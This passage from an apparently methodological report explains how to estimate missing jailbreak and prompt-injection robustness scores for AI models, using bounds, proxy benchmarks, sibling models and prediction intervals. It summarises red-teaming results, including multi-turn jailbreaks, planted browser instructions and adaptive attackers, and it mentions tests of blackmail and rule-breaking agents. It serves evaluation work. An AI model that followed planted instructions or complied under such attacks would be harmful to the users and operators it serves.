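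Feng and colleagues estimate the spread from the number of successes on each request instead of borrowing it. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error below 2 points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. Few public tables include these counts. When only the one-attempt rate p is available, the rate within N attempts lies between p and 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ if the attacker doesn't learn from failures. For Opus 5, that range is 0.2% to 3.0%, which is too wide to rank it against similar models.

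Judge errors also add up over repeated attempts. Beyer and colleagues point out that each additional answer gives the judge another chance to mislabel a failed attack as a success. FAR.AI's judge did this on 2.3% of failed attacks. If such errors were independent, a model that resisted all 15 attempts would still appear to fail at least once about 29% of the time.

The success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios with at least one success need separate columns because they can move in opposite directions. In Anthropic's coding test, adding a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 lowered the success rate per attempt from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40.

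### Results that are only bounds

With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in the 129 browser environments, but the true attack success rate could still be above zero. If the environments are a fair sample of similar ones, the 95% upper limit on the share that this attacker could break is about 2.3%, found by solving (1 − p)¹²⁹ = 0.05 for p. The table should contain "0 to 2.3%" instead of 0. The calculation uses the 129 environments as the sample because the attacker's 10 attempts in each environment aren't independent. Using all 1,290 attempts would give a limit ten times lower.

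FAR.AI's cost of "more than $14,000" for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is also a bound. Entering it as $14,000 would treat a lower limit as a measurement and make the two models look equally robust. The cost also belongs in a separate column from success rates.

A saturated test, on which the best models all score near the maximum, also produces bounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both score 1.00 on the 100 prompts in HELM's version of SimpleSafetyTests, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. In the AIMS Lab's analysis of HELM's *HarmBench* data, one of 81 models got the same result on every item. The analysis estimates ability from the mix of successes and failures, so it can't produce a finite estimate for that model.

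Anthropic retired a prompt injection benchmark called ART because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. A saturated test may still be somewhat useful for estimation, though. The AIMS Lab marks HELM's *HarmBench* as saturated, yet the scores that the Future of Life Institute copied range from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5. The test can separate a weak model from a strong one even if it can't rank the strongest, so its column should stay, with scores at the ceiling marked as "at least this good".

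### The model and the protected product

A company can add safeguards around a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic's auto mode scans the material an agent reads for planted instructions and blocks tool calls that look dangerous. These are the success rates per attempt in the browser test, with thinking on:

| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
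| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |

With auto mode on, the models' results barely differ, although their unprotected rates differ more than thirtyfold. The second column is useful for choosing a browser product, but it would be a poor guide to how the models score on a test without safeguards.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the zero for Opus 5, but Anthropic's card shows that it applies only with auto mode. VentureBeat similarly warned that Opus 4.8's browser figure with safeguards doesn't apply to developers using the API, where the model comes without them. A leaderboard that ranks models through the API needs the figure measured without safeguards.

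The record should name the safeguards and give a date, because "with safeguards" is too vague. VentureBeat gives 0.5% for Opus 4.8 from the May card, while the July card gives 0.08% with auto mode, and the safeguards probably differed. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* provides some of this information by adding labels such as "with output moderation" to system names. The AIMS Lab's AgentDojo page lists GPT-4o once without an added defence, with an accuracy of 0.445, and four times with different defences, with accuracies from 0.17 to 0.51.

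Reasoning settings also need separate rows. Without safeguards, turning on thinking lowered attackers' success against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in the coding test, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test. An estimator who has only the result with thinking therefore can't use a standard correction to estimate the result without it.

### Figures from the model's developer

Developers publish many of the available results, so excluding them all would leave many more gaps in the table. These results should stay if the record shows who wrote the attacks, who ran the test and who published the score, which may be three different parties. In the *HarmBench* and IPI examples, the details of the test explain large differences in scores without assuming developer bias.

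A developer's comparison with rivals needs more care than a score for its own model. Anthropic ran the IPI benchmark on Claude models without added safeguards but tested rivals through public endpoints, which may include safeguards. If anything, that difference should favour the rivals. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was at a disadvantage because it was one of the targets in the competition that supplied the attacks, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's result isn't directly comparable.

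Attacks developed on one group of models can also be less effective on another. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, improves through practice. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade practised on earlier models before attacking the new ones, which may explain some of the new models' advantage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also includes a Shade test, with 85 recorded agent tasks, and warns that Shade trained against Claude models. This could make a non-Claude model look more robust than it is.

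The best check on developer-reported scores is to compare them with an outside tester's scores for the same models, on the same test with the same settings. If the developers' scores are consistently better, an analyst can correct for the difference. If too few models have both scores, the analyst can estimate the missing score with and without developer-reported results and compare the two estimates.

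### What to convert, separate or discard

A score should be converted only when the published data determine the result. For example, a robustness score of 0.963 can be converted to an attack success rate of 3.7%, and a rate can be calculated from counts. A single-attempt rate can be converted to a multi-attempt rate only if the source publishes counts for each scenario or request. Otherwise, the range of possible values should be recorded.

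Results go in separate columns if they differ in attacks, harness, judge, number of attempts or definition of success. They go in separate rows if they differ in model version, reasoning setting, system prompt or safeguards. If one of these details is unknown, the result stays separate until it is clear that the detail doesn't matter. A bound goes in the column for its test and is marked as a bound.

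The table should exclude duplicates of a run, averages whose components it already includes, and results that can't be matched to a model version. It should also exclude any comparison that the tester says is invalid, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's IPI result, unless someone reruns the test with suitable attacks.

Keeping columns strictly separate can leave some with too few models to be useful. Two columns can be merged if enough models have results in both and the differences between those results are no larger than sampling error would produce. If one column is higher by a steady amount, that amount is subtracted first. HELM's plain and attacked versions of *HarmBench* don't meet this condition, because the difference was about 8 points for GPT-4o mini and 29 for Claude 3 Haiku.

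## Testing whether other safety evaluations predict the missing one

Separate columns keep an estimator from mixing unlike results. To find which column can help fill a gap in another, the estimator needs the reference panel, the models that have both a proxy result and a direct run of the target benchmark. The two scores should rise and fall together across those models. The reason they do should also apply to the next model, because the estimate is always for a model outside the panel.

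The Spearman rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two tests agree on the order of the models. Rank the models from best to worst on each test, and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

ρ is +1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a ρ of 0.7 means that the proxy puts two randomly chosen models in the right order about 75% of the time. A ρ of 0.2 lowers this to about 57%, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

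A high correlation between two scores can still mislead. Suppose every developer on the panel that trained its models to resist jailbreaks also trained them to resist prompt injection. The two scores would correlate until some developer worked on one problem and neglected the other. The correlation is more durable between two tests of whether a model carries out a user's harmful requests, because the same training should affect both.

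### Agent tests that rank the same models differently

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer choosing a model could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks, with the official code and scoring, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine organisations.

In R-Judge, the model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. In the other three tests, the model acts as the agent. InjecAgent and AgentDojo measure its resistance to indirect prompt injection, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task it completes when a user asks for one. Eighteen models have usable scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but only five have an AgentDojo score.

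Here are five of the 18. Higher scores are safer. The R-Judge column gives specificity, the share of harmless records that the model labels as harmless.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

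Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. Part of its AgentHarm result may reflect limited capability rather than safety, since AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

The rank correlation is +0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The median for these three pairs of safety benchmarks is 0.02. Wang and colleagues also report a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks, but that figure includes two knowledge tests as well as the three safety benchmarks.

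The disagreement is unlikely to come from having too few test items. When Wang and colleagues split each of the three tests into random halves, scores on the two halves had correlations of at least 0.96 after a correction for the shorter length. The tests measure different behaviours, so there was little reason to expect them to agree. InjecAgent and AgentDojo should agree, since both measure resistance to prompt injection, but the two share only five models, which is too few to tell whether they do.

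Invalid answers add some uncertainty to the InjecAgent column. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid answer on only 116 of 300 items, and its score of 0.32 is based only on those. The score would be 0.74 if the invalid answers were counted as safe and 0.12 if they were counted as successful attacks.

An earlier study, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), found no agreement either. It ran 12 models on four benchmarks covering misuse by the user, prompt injection, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. It measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and about 0.25 by chance for four unrelated rankings. W was 0.10, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of (4 × 0.10 − 1)/3 = −0.2 between pairs of tests. The p-value was 0.94, so the result is no evidence of agreement, but it is also not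 good evidence that the tests rank models in opposite orders. The four benchmarks include InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo, so the study mainly adds a second set of models, not new tests.

### Why small panels mislead

Scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of +0.02 across 18 models. When Wang and colleagues had results for only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off in which models that refuse harmful tasks also raise false alarms about harmless ones.

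Chance can easily produce a figure like the first one. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, the standard deviation of their correlation is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.16 for 41. Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, and in a quarter of the groups the correlation was either at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

Searching through many tests for a good proxy makes a chance correlation more likely to turn up. If someone tries ten unrelated tests on a seven-model panel, and each has a one in four chance of showing a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, at least one will do so about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰, if the tests are independent). Writing down the expected proxy and the reason for choosing it before looking at the correlations is easy and helps protect against this.

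Adding models helps less when they come from the same few developers, because a developer's models tend to share training data and methods. Leaving out one developer at a time changed the correlation from +0.02 to values between −0.22 and +0.39. Anyone estimating a score should run the same check on any proxy, and be suspicious of one whose correlation depends on a single developer.

The correlation also depends on which of a test's scores is used. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. A program that labels everything unsafe would catch all the unsafe records and be right 52.7% of the time, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of 21 models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. F1 correlates at +0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge.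 Specificity, the share of safe records the model labels safe, comes from the same R-Judge answers but correlates with MMLU at only +0.16.

### A pair of tests that agrees

The strongest link Wang and colleagues found was between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test that combined 50 harmful requests from StrongREJECT with three published jailbreak templates. Across 19 models, the correlation between the two was +0.72 after adjusting for general capability.

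To make the adjustment, they ranked the models on both tests and on a capability score, which was the average of MMLU and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions). They then used a straight-line fit to remove the part of each safety ranking explained by capability, and correlated what was left. The result shows that the two tests don't agree merely because capable models do well on both. Anyone estimating a missing score would still need to check how well the unadjusted scores predict each other, since the table contains unadjusted scores.

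The most convincing reason for the agreement is that both tests measure whether a model complies with a harmful request from the user. One test gives the model tools and the other wraps the request in a jailbreak, but both require the model to recognise the harm and refuse, which developers train models to do. In a prompt injection test, the bad instruction doesn't come from the user, so a model could refuse every harmful request from users and still follow a planted instruction. InjecAgent's adjusted correlation with the jailbreak test was +0.21, R-Judge's was −0.11, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

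Other explanations for the agreement seem weaker. Shared judging errors could create some of it, since both tests use OpenAI models as judges. However, a Gemini judge ranked the models almost identically on the jailbreak test (0.98), and replacing the AgentHarm scores with refusal rates judged by Gemini lowered the correlation only from +0.72 to +0.67. Both scores would also rise together if some models refused everything. Wang and colleagues checked this with harmless prompts that look dangerous, and found no association between refusing them and scoring well on AgentHarm.

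The strength of the link is unclear. The 95% interval runs from +0.17 to +0.97, so the proxy could be nearly useless or excellent. Treating the 19 models as independent would give a narrower interval, roughly +0.4 to +0.9, but Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers because models from the same company resemble each other. Two more models have jailbreak scores but no usable AgentHarm score. If both were very safe on AgentHarm, the interval would widen, running from −0.22 to +0.90.

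This was also the largest of nine associations between a safety benchmark and an outside measure, and the largest of several estimates tends to be too high. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole association. The p-value was 0.0005, or about 0.005 after multiplying by nine to correct for the nine comparisons, though Wang and colleagues don't claim this level of significance because they planned later analyses after seeing earlier results.

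Saturation can also hide a relationship between two evaluations. With a single jailbreak template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and the correlation with AgentHarm was only +0.50.

AgentHarm is therefore a reasonable candidate predictor when the target benchmark is a jailbreak test of the same kind. The panel contains no model released in 2026, so anyone using AgentHarm to estimate a current model's score should first check that it still predicts the target benchmark.

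### Plain requests and attacked requests

Results for plain harmful requests are easier to find than results under attack. But in the HELM comparison of nine older models, the loss under attack varied too much for a fixed correction to the plain-request results to predict the results under attack. A newer benchmark shows the same problem on current open-weight models.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful requests in 11 categories. Each system received the requests once in plain form and again after the testers had applied published jailbreaks. The results cover 11 such attacks. The difference is the resilience gap:

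resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

On average, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. But Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, which no system had done in version 0.5.

The average gap of 7.57 points combines two very different groups. The three systems in the benchmark's small class (31 billion parameters or fewer) had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five large systems must have averaged about −0.5 points, since (8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21)/5 ≈ −0.5. Adding 7.57 points to every plain-request result would underestimate the unsafe rate of a typical small system by about 13 points and overestimate that of a typical large one by about 8. Separate corrections for small and large systems would fit this panel better, but Maple and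 colleagues call the size difference preliminary, and three small systems provide little data for estimating a correction.

A negative gap has several possible causes. The system may refuse because it recognises the jailbreak, or it may not understand the altered request. The judge may also miss a harmful answer in an unusual format. Maple and colleagues can't tell which of these happened. The cause matters for a proxy because a system that refuses familiar jailbreaks may do much worse when the target benchmark uses new ones.

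The ranking of harm categories also changed under attack. Systems gave unsafe responses to only 1.56% of plain requests about violent crime, the lowest rate of any category, but to 16.67% under attack. Across all categories, rates ranged from 1.56% to 20.31% on plain requests and from 14.78% to 22.66% under attack. A very low rate on plain requests is therefore weak evidence of a low rate under attack. The low figures are also imprecise, since 1.56% is three responses out of 192.

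On 859 responses labelled by people, the judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of responses even if every response were safe, and it flagged only 18.65%. The human-labelled responses were probably harder to judge, or at least different, so an estimator can't use the published error rates to correct the scores.

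Human judges also have limits. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on whether each was unsafe, with a reliability of 0.88, but only one reviewer labelled each of the rest.

Maple and colleagues grade systems relative to a reference system, which removes the judge errors that all systems share, but not errors that depend on the style or length of a system's answers. These remaining errors can make a good proxy look weak, or create a correlation between two tests that use the same judge. An estimator has to predict the score that the target benchmark's own judge would give, including its errors, so a proxy with a more accurate judge won't necessarily predict that score better.

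### One turn and several turns

Many jailbreak tests give the attacker one message. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) suggests that a target benchmark with longer conversations may produce quite different results. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need more testing and protection. Their figures are still useful because they cover 15 closed models under both conditions, with 2,006 single-turn prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total.

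The table gives attack success rates for the eight models whose rates differed by more than 15 points, plus Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | One turn | Several turns | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
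| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

Sampling error is too small to explain the larger differences. The models averaged about 97 multi-turn conversations each. Even if we count conversations rather than individual attacks, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate is about 9 points.

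For these nine models, the squared rank differences add up to 72, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 72)/(9 × 80) = +0.40. The two rankings probably agree better across all 15 models, because the table contains every model with a large difference and only one of the other seven. All five Claude models, for example, had low rates in both tests. The single-turn score gives some information about the multi-turn score but would be a bad substitute for it. GPT-5.4's single-turn score of 2.74% is 22 points below its multi-turn score.

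The Nova models did better in the multi-turn test (the negative differences) because it used different attacks, and perhaps different topics. Extra turns can't make a model harder for the best attacker to break, since an attacker with several turns could always send a single-turn prompt first. Conley and Chang chose prompts that were likely to succeed and didn't recheck the success labels from their testing pipeline, so the rates describe only these two sets of attacks.

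They recommend publishing both rates, and the table supports that regardless of any interest Cisco has in the recommendation. An estimator therefore needs either a proxy that uses the same kind of conversation as the target benchmark or a panel large enough to learn how the two rates are related.

### General capability as a proxy

Nearly every model has capability scores, so a close link between capability and robustness would make most missing robustness scores easy to estimate. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed the standard way to test for such a link in *Safetywashing*. They put chat models' scores on capability benchmarks on the same scale and found the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models. They used this sum, which captured about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They calculated the rank correlation between these capability scores and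 the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 0.40 as low. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. MT-Bench, a conversation test that people had used to measure alignment, had a correlation of 0.79 with the capability score. Ren and colleagues saw this high correlation as a fault, since a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. But it helps with estimating a missing score, because a benchmark that mostly measures capability is easy to predict.

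According to Conley and Chang's summary of the 2024 results, scores on robustness benchmarks correlated strongly with capability when the attacks were fixed, but much less when the attacks adapted to the model. The models in that study are now old, so the correlations may well have changed.

In the 2026 data from Wang and colleagues, the correlation between capability and the jailbreak test was +0.08 on 21 models and +0.34 on an expanded panel of 41, with an interval from +0.03 to +0.60 for the larger panel. Both correlations are low by the 2024 standard. The increase could be due to chance, since the interval for the change includes zero.

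Among the more capable models on the larger panel, jailbreak safety ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, so knowing that a model is capable would do little to narrow an estimate of its score. Capability also has no consistent relation to safety in general. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 on the original panel but only −0.16 on 40 models.

The developer seems to matter more. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found large differences in jailbreak safety between developers, with an effect size of 0.57 on a scale where 1 means the developer explains all the remaining variation. The finding is based on 33 models from seven developers and may not hold for others. It suggests looking at other models from the same developer before looking at the model's own results on other evaluations.

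### How well one model predicts its sibling

A sibling is another model from the same family, such as a smaller version or the previous release. Using a sibling's measured score on the target benchmark as the estimate avoids differences between tests, but it requires assuming that the two models respond alike.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how alike sibling models are when their developer changes almost nothing. They started with 75 small models of 1 billion parameters, three for each of 25 collections of training data. The three differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

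For each pair of models, they correlated the two models' per-prompt shares of non-refusals and corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts. Models from different runs on the same data overlapped hardly more than models trained on entirely different data. The most successful of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

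A leaderboard usually needs the overall rate at which models broke. The data accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of examples in safety training. All three shares have wide uncertainty intervals.

Chang and colleagues estimate that when one model's overall rate is used to estimate the average for models trained on the same data, the standard error is 3.44 points. If two siblings vary independently around that average, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 3.44 × √2 ≈ 4.9 points, even though they share the same data, size and type of safety training. This figure comes from small models scored by a judge that missed many refusals, so it may not apply to commercial models. Still, a margin of error of only 1 or 2 points on an estimate from a sibling would be suspicious.

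Commercial siblings differ in far more than a random seed, and their scores can differ widely. In Conley and Chang's multi-turn test, 24.68% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, compared with 12.18% against its Mini version and 12.61% against its Nano version. Nova Lite's rate was 28.87%, and Nova 2 Lite's was 7.89%. On AgentHarm, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.78 and Llama-3.3-70B only 0.39. The five Claude models had much closer multi-turn rates, from 11.16% to 16.20%, so a sibling's score can be a fair guide in a family that has been consistent so far. In an inconsistent family it can be badly misleading, as the Grok results on F5's leaderboard show.

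A model's score in one configuration can be a poor proxy for its score in another. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, lowered its multi-turn rate by 45 points.

### Which proxies to try first

The table lists the proxies in order, starting with those we have the strongest reason to expect to agree with the target benchmark. The kind listed first has hardly been tested, so an estimator who has such a proxy should still check it on a reference panel.

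| Proxy | Evidence | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Same harm and same attack setting | InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test prompt injection, but share only five models | First choice in principle; unproven |
| Same harm, different attack setting | AgentHarm and the StrongREJECT-based test: +0.72 after adjustment, 19 models, interval +0.17 to +0.97 | Promising; check on current models |
| Same harm, one turn instead of several | Differences from −35 to +55 points on 15 closed models | Weak unless the panel shows a stable relation |
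| Same harm, without the attack | Mean gap about 21 points for three small systems and near zero for five large ones | Weak; no single correction works |
| Sibling model on the target benchmark | About 5 points of error between near-identical small models; 12 to 39 points between some commercial siblings | Only for families with a consistent record, in the same configuration |
| Different harm or different attacker | InjecAgent and AgentHarm: −0.33; InjecAgent and the jailbreak test: +0.21 after adjustment | Not on its own |
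| Judging safety instead of acting safely | R-Judge and the jailbreak test: −0.11 after adjustment | No support |
| General capability score | +0.08 on 21 models, +0.34 on 41 | At most a minor addition to a better proxy |

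## Calculating an estimate and its uncertainty

The simplest way to estimate the target score from a proxy result is to fit a straight line to the reference panel and read off the target score at the new model's proxy score. Because the line gives a number even when the proxy is useless, the estimate also needs a prediction interval and a comparison with the panel's average target score, which doesn't depend on the proxy. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a later direct result with a stated probability.

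The worked example predicts AgentHarm scores from InjecAgent scores, using the 18 models for which Wang and colleagues have usable scores on these two tests and on R-Judge. InjecAgent tests resistance to planted instructions, while AgentHarm tests compliance with harmful requests from users, so InjecAgent should be a poor proxy for AgentHarm, and a sound calculation should show that.

### Choosing the scale

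Robustness scores lie between 0 and 1, but a straight-line fit can predict scores outside that range, such as 1.04. A percentage point also matters more near the ends of the range than in the middle. Lowering an attack success rate from 50% to 49% barely changes the number of successful attacks, while lowering it from 2% to 1% halves that number.

The logit scale deals with both problems. It replaces a score s with the logarithm of its odds:

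logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s))

Scores of 0.50, 0.98 and 0.99 have logits of 0, 3.89 and 4.60. The step from 0.98 to 0.99 is therefore about 0.7 in logits, the same as the step from 0.50 to 0.67. After fitting the line to logits, the estimator converts a prediction z back to a score with s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which always lies between 0 and 1.

An interval calculated on the logit scale becomes lopsided when converted back to the ordinary scale, and it stays between 0 and 1. Suppose the estimate is 0.97, or 3.48 on the logit scale, with a margin of 1.2 on either side. Converted back, the interval runs from 0.91 to 0.99. A margin of 0.06 on the ordinary scale would have given an interval from 0.91 to 1.03, which exceeds the maximum possible score of 1.

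Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite logits, so the estimator has to move them slightly inwards, and the result depends on how far. For a model that resisted attacks in all 129 of a test's environments, entering the score as 0.999 gives a logit of 6.9, while 0.9999 gives 9.2. Adding half a success and half a failure to the counts, a common correction, gives 5.6. On a small panel, that choice alone could tilt the fitted line. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on the true rate, so it's worth trying two or three replacements to see whether the estimate changes.

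The logit is close to a straight line in the middle of the range, so it makes little difference there. AgentHarm scores on this panel run from 0.24 to 0.89, so the example uses the ordinary scale, which is easier to follow.

### Fitting the line

Let x be a model's InjecAgent score and y its AgentHarm score. Their averages over the 18 models are 0.716 and 0.562. The least-squares slope is

Σ(x − 0.716)(y − 0.562) / Σ(x − 0.716)² = −0.140/0.882 = −0.159

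and the line has to pass through the two averages, which gives

estimated AgentHarm score = 0.676 − 0.159 × InjecAgent score

A new model with an InjecAgent score of 0.87 gets an estimate of 0.676 − 0.159 × 0.87 ≈ 0.54.

The slope is negative, so a model that resists planted instructions better gets a slightly worse estimate for resisting harmful requests. There's no good reason to believe this relationship is real. The ordinary correlation, which uses the scores instead of their ranks, is −0.18, so the line accounts for only 3% of the variance. The slope's standard error is 0.22, which is larger than the slope's magnitude. Leaving out Meta's three Llama models changes the correlation to +0.07.

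Three models on the panel have an InjecAgent score of 0.87, but their AgentHarm scores are 0.77 (o3-mini), 0.60 (GPT-4.1) and 0.51 (GPT-4.1-mini). GPT-4o-mini has an InjecAgent score of 0.89 and an AgentHarm score of 0.31.

### Attaching a prediction interval

The residuals are the differences between the panel's actual scores and the line. Their typical size is the residual spread:

s = √(Σ residual²/(n − 2)) = √(0.697/16) ≈ 0.209

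The 90% prediction interval for a new model with proxy score x₀ is

estimate ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)²)

Here x̄ is the panel's average proxy score, and t is 1.75 for 18 models. The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's distance from the line. The other two terms account for error in the line and add up to only 0.08 here. The margin is 0.38, so the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.92.

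The interval is wider than the range of scores across all 18 panel models (0.24 to 0.89), so it gives almost no information about this model. Adding models would hardly narrow it, because even a panel of a thousand with the same scatter would leave a margin of about 0.34. Repeating the calculation on the logit scale gives the same estimate of 0.54, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.87.

If we ignore InjecAgent and use the panel average for every new model, the estimate is 0.56, the spread around it is 0.206, and the 90% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.93. This interval is slightly narrower than the one from the fitted line because InjecAgent explains too little of the variation in scores to offset the extra error from estimating a slope.

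A more direct comparison leaves out one model at a time, recalculates the line and the panel average from the other 17, and uses each to predict the omitted model's score. Over the 18 models, the average error is 0.197 with the line and 0.184 with the panel average. The proxy's weakness is visible only in the comparison with the panel average, because an estimate of 0.54 looks reasonable on its own.

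### How strong a proxy has to be

If a proxy has correlation r with the target, the spread that remains after using the proxy is √(1 − r²) times the target's original spread. The table applies this rule to a new model with an average proxy score, using a panel like the one in the example, with 18 models and a spread of 0.206.

| Correlation with the target | Spread removed | Margin of the 90% interval |
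|---|---|---|
| No proxy, panel average only | 0% | ±0.37 |
| 0.50 | 13% | ±0.33 |
| 0.72 | 31% | ±0.26 |
| 0.90 | 56% | ±0.17 |
| 0.95 | 69% | ±0.12 |

These reductions are smaller than the share of variance explained, because the width of an interval depends on the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. A correlation of 0.72 explains 52% of the variance, but halving the standard deviation takes a correlation of 0.87.

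The 0.72 is also the correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, the largest that Wang and colleagues found after adjusting for capability. It is a rank correlation, so the rule applies only roughly. Its 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. The proxy would remove about 1% of the spread at the low end and about 76% at the high end.

Regressing on several proxies at once requires a larger panel than regressing on one, because each proxy adds a coefficient to estimate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested an alternative for tables in which two benchmarks often share only 5 to 12 models. It fits a separate line for each proxy and averages the predictions, giving more weight to proxies that explain more of the variance. It skips any proxy that shares fewer than five models with the target and makes no prediction if none is left.

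### Conformal intervals

The interval formula assumes that the errors around the line are roughly normal and have the same spread along its whole length. Conformal prediction doesn't need that assumption, because it sets the interval's width from the errors on models that weren't used to fit the line.

1. Split the reference panel into two groups without looking at the target scores, and fit the line to the first group.
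2. Use the line to predict the target scores of the second group, and sort the absolute errors from smallest to largest.
3. With m models in the second group, calculate 0.9 × (m + 1), round it up, and take the error at that position in the sorted list.
4. Add that error to the new model's estimate and subtract it to get the 90% interval.

One way to try this on the 18 models is to list them alphabetically and put every other one in the first group. The line fitted to these nine is 0.428 + 0.269 × InjecAgent score. Its slope is positive, while the full panel's was negative, which is another sign that the relation is mostly noise. The errors on the other nine models are 0.02, 0.06, 0.07, 0.16, 0.26, 0.36, 0.38, 0.40 and 0.41.

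With m = 9, the position is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is the largest error. A new model with an InjecAgent score of 0.87 gets an estimate of 0.66 and an interval from about 0.26 to 1.07, which we can cut off at 1. Using the average of the first nine models instead of the line gives an interval from 0.24 to 0.97, so again the proxy doesn't help.

The method works because, if the new model is the same sort of model as the nine in the second group, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all ten errors are sorted. The new model's error has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest, so 90% of the time it will be no larger than the largest of the nine observed errors.

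A 90% interval needs at least nine models in the second group, in addition to the models used to fit the line. With only eight, the new model's error would be larger than all of theirs one time in nine. An interval as wide as the largest observed error would therefore cover the new error only 89% of the time, and no finite interval could guarantee 90%. An 80% interval needs at least four models in the second group, and a 95% interval needs at least 19.

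The 90% is an average over all the panels an estimator could have used. A particular group of nine may have unusually small errors, which would make the interval too narrow. With nine models, about one panel in twenty would give an interval that covers fewer than 72% of new models. A larger second group makes this less likely.

A bigger concern is whether the new model is similar to those in the panel. The symmetry fails if the new model is newer than every model in the panel, if it comes from a developer whose models behave differently, or if the developer withheld the score because it was bad. The 18 models also come from only eight developers, so related models may have similar errors, and nine errors may carry less information than nine independent ones. An analyst can partly check this by putting all of a developer's models in the same group and seeing whether the errors grow.

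### Predicting from a whole table

Matrix completion uses all the known scores in a table of models and benchmarks to predict the missing ones, whereas a line fitted to one proxy uses only a model's score on that proxy.

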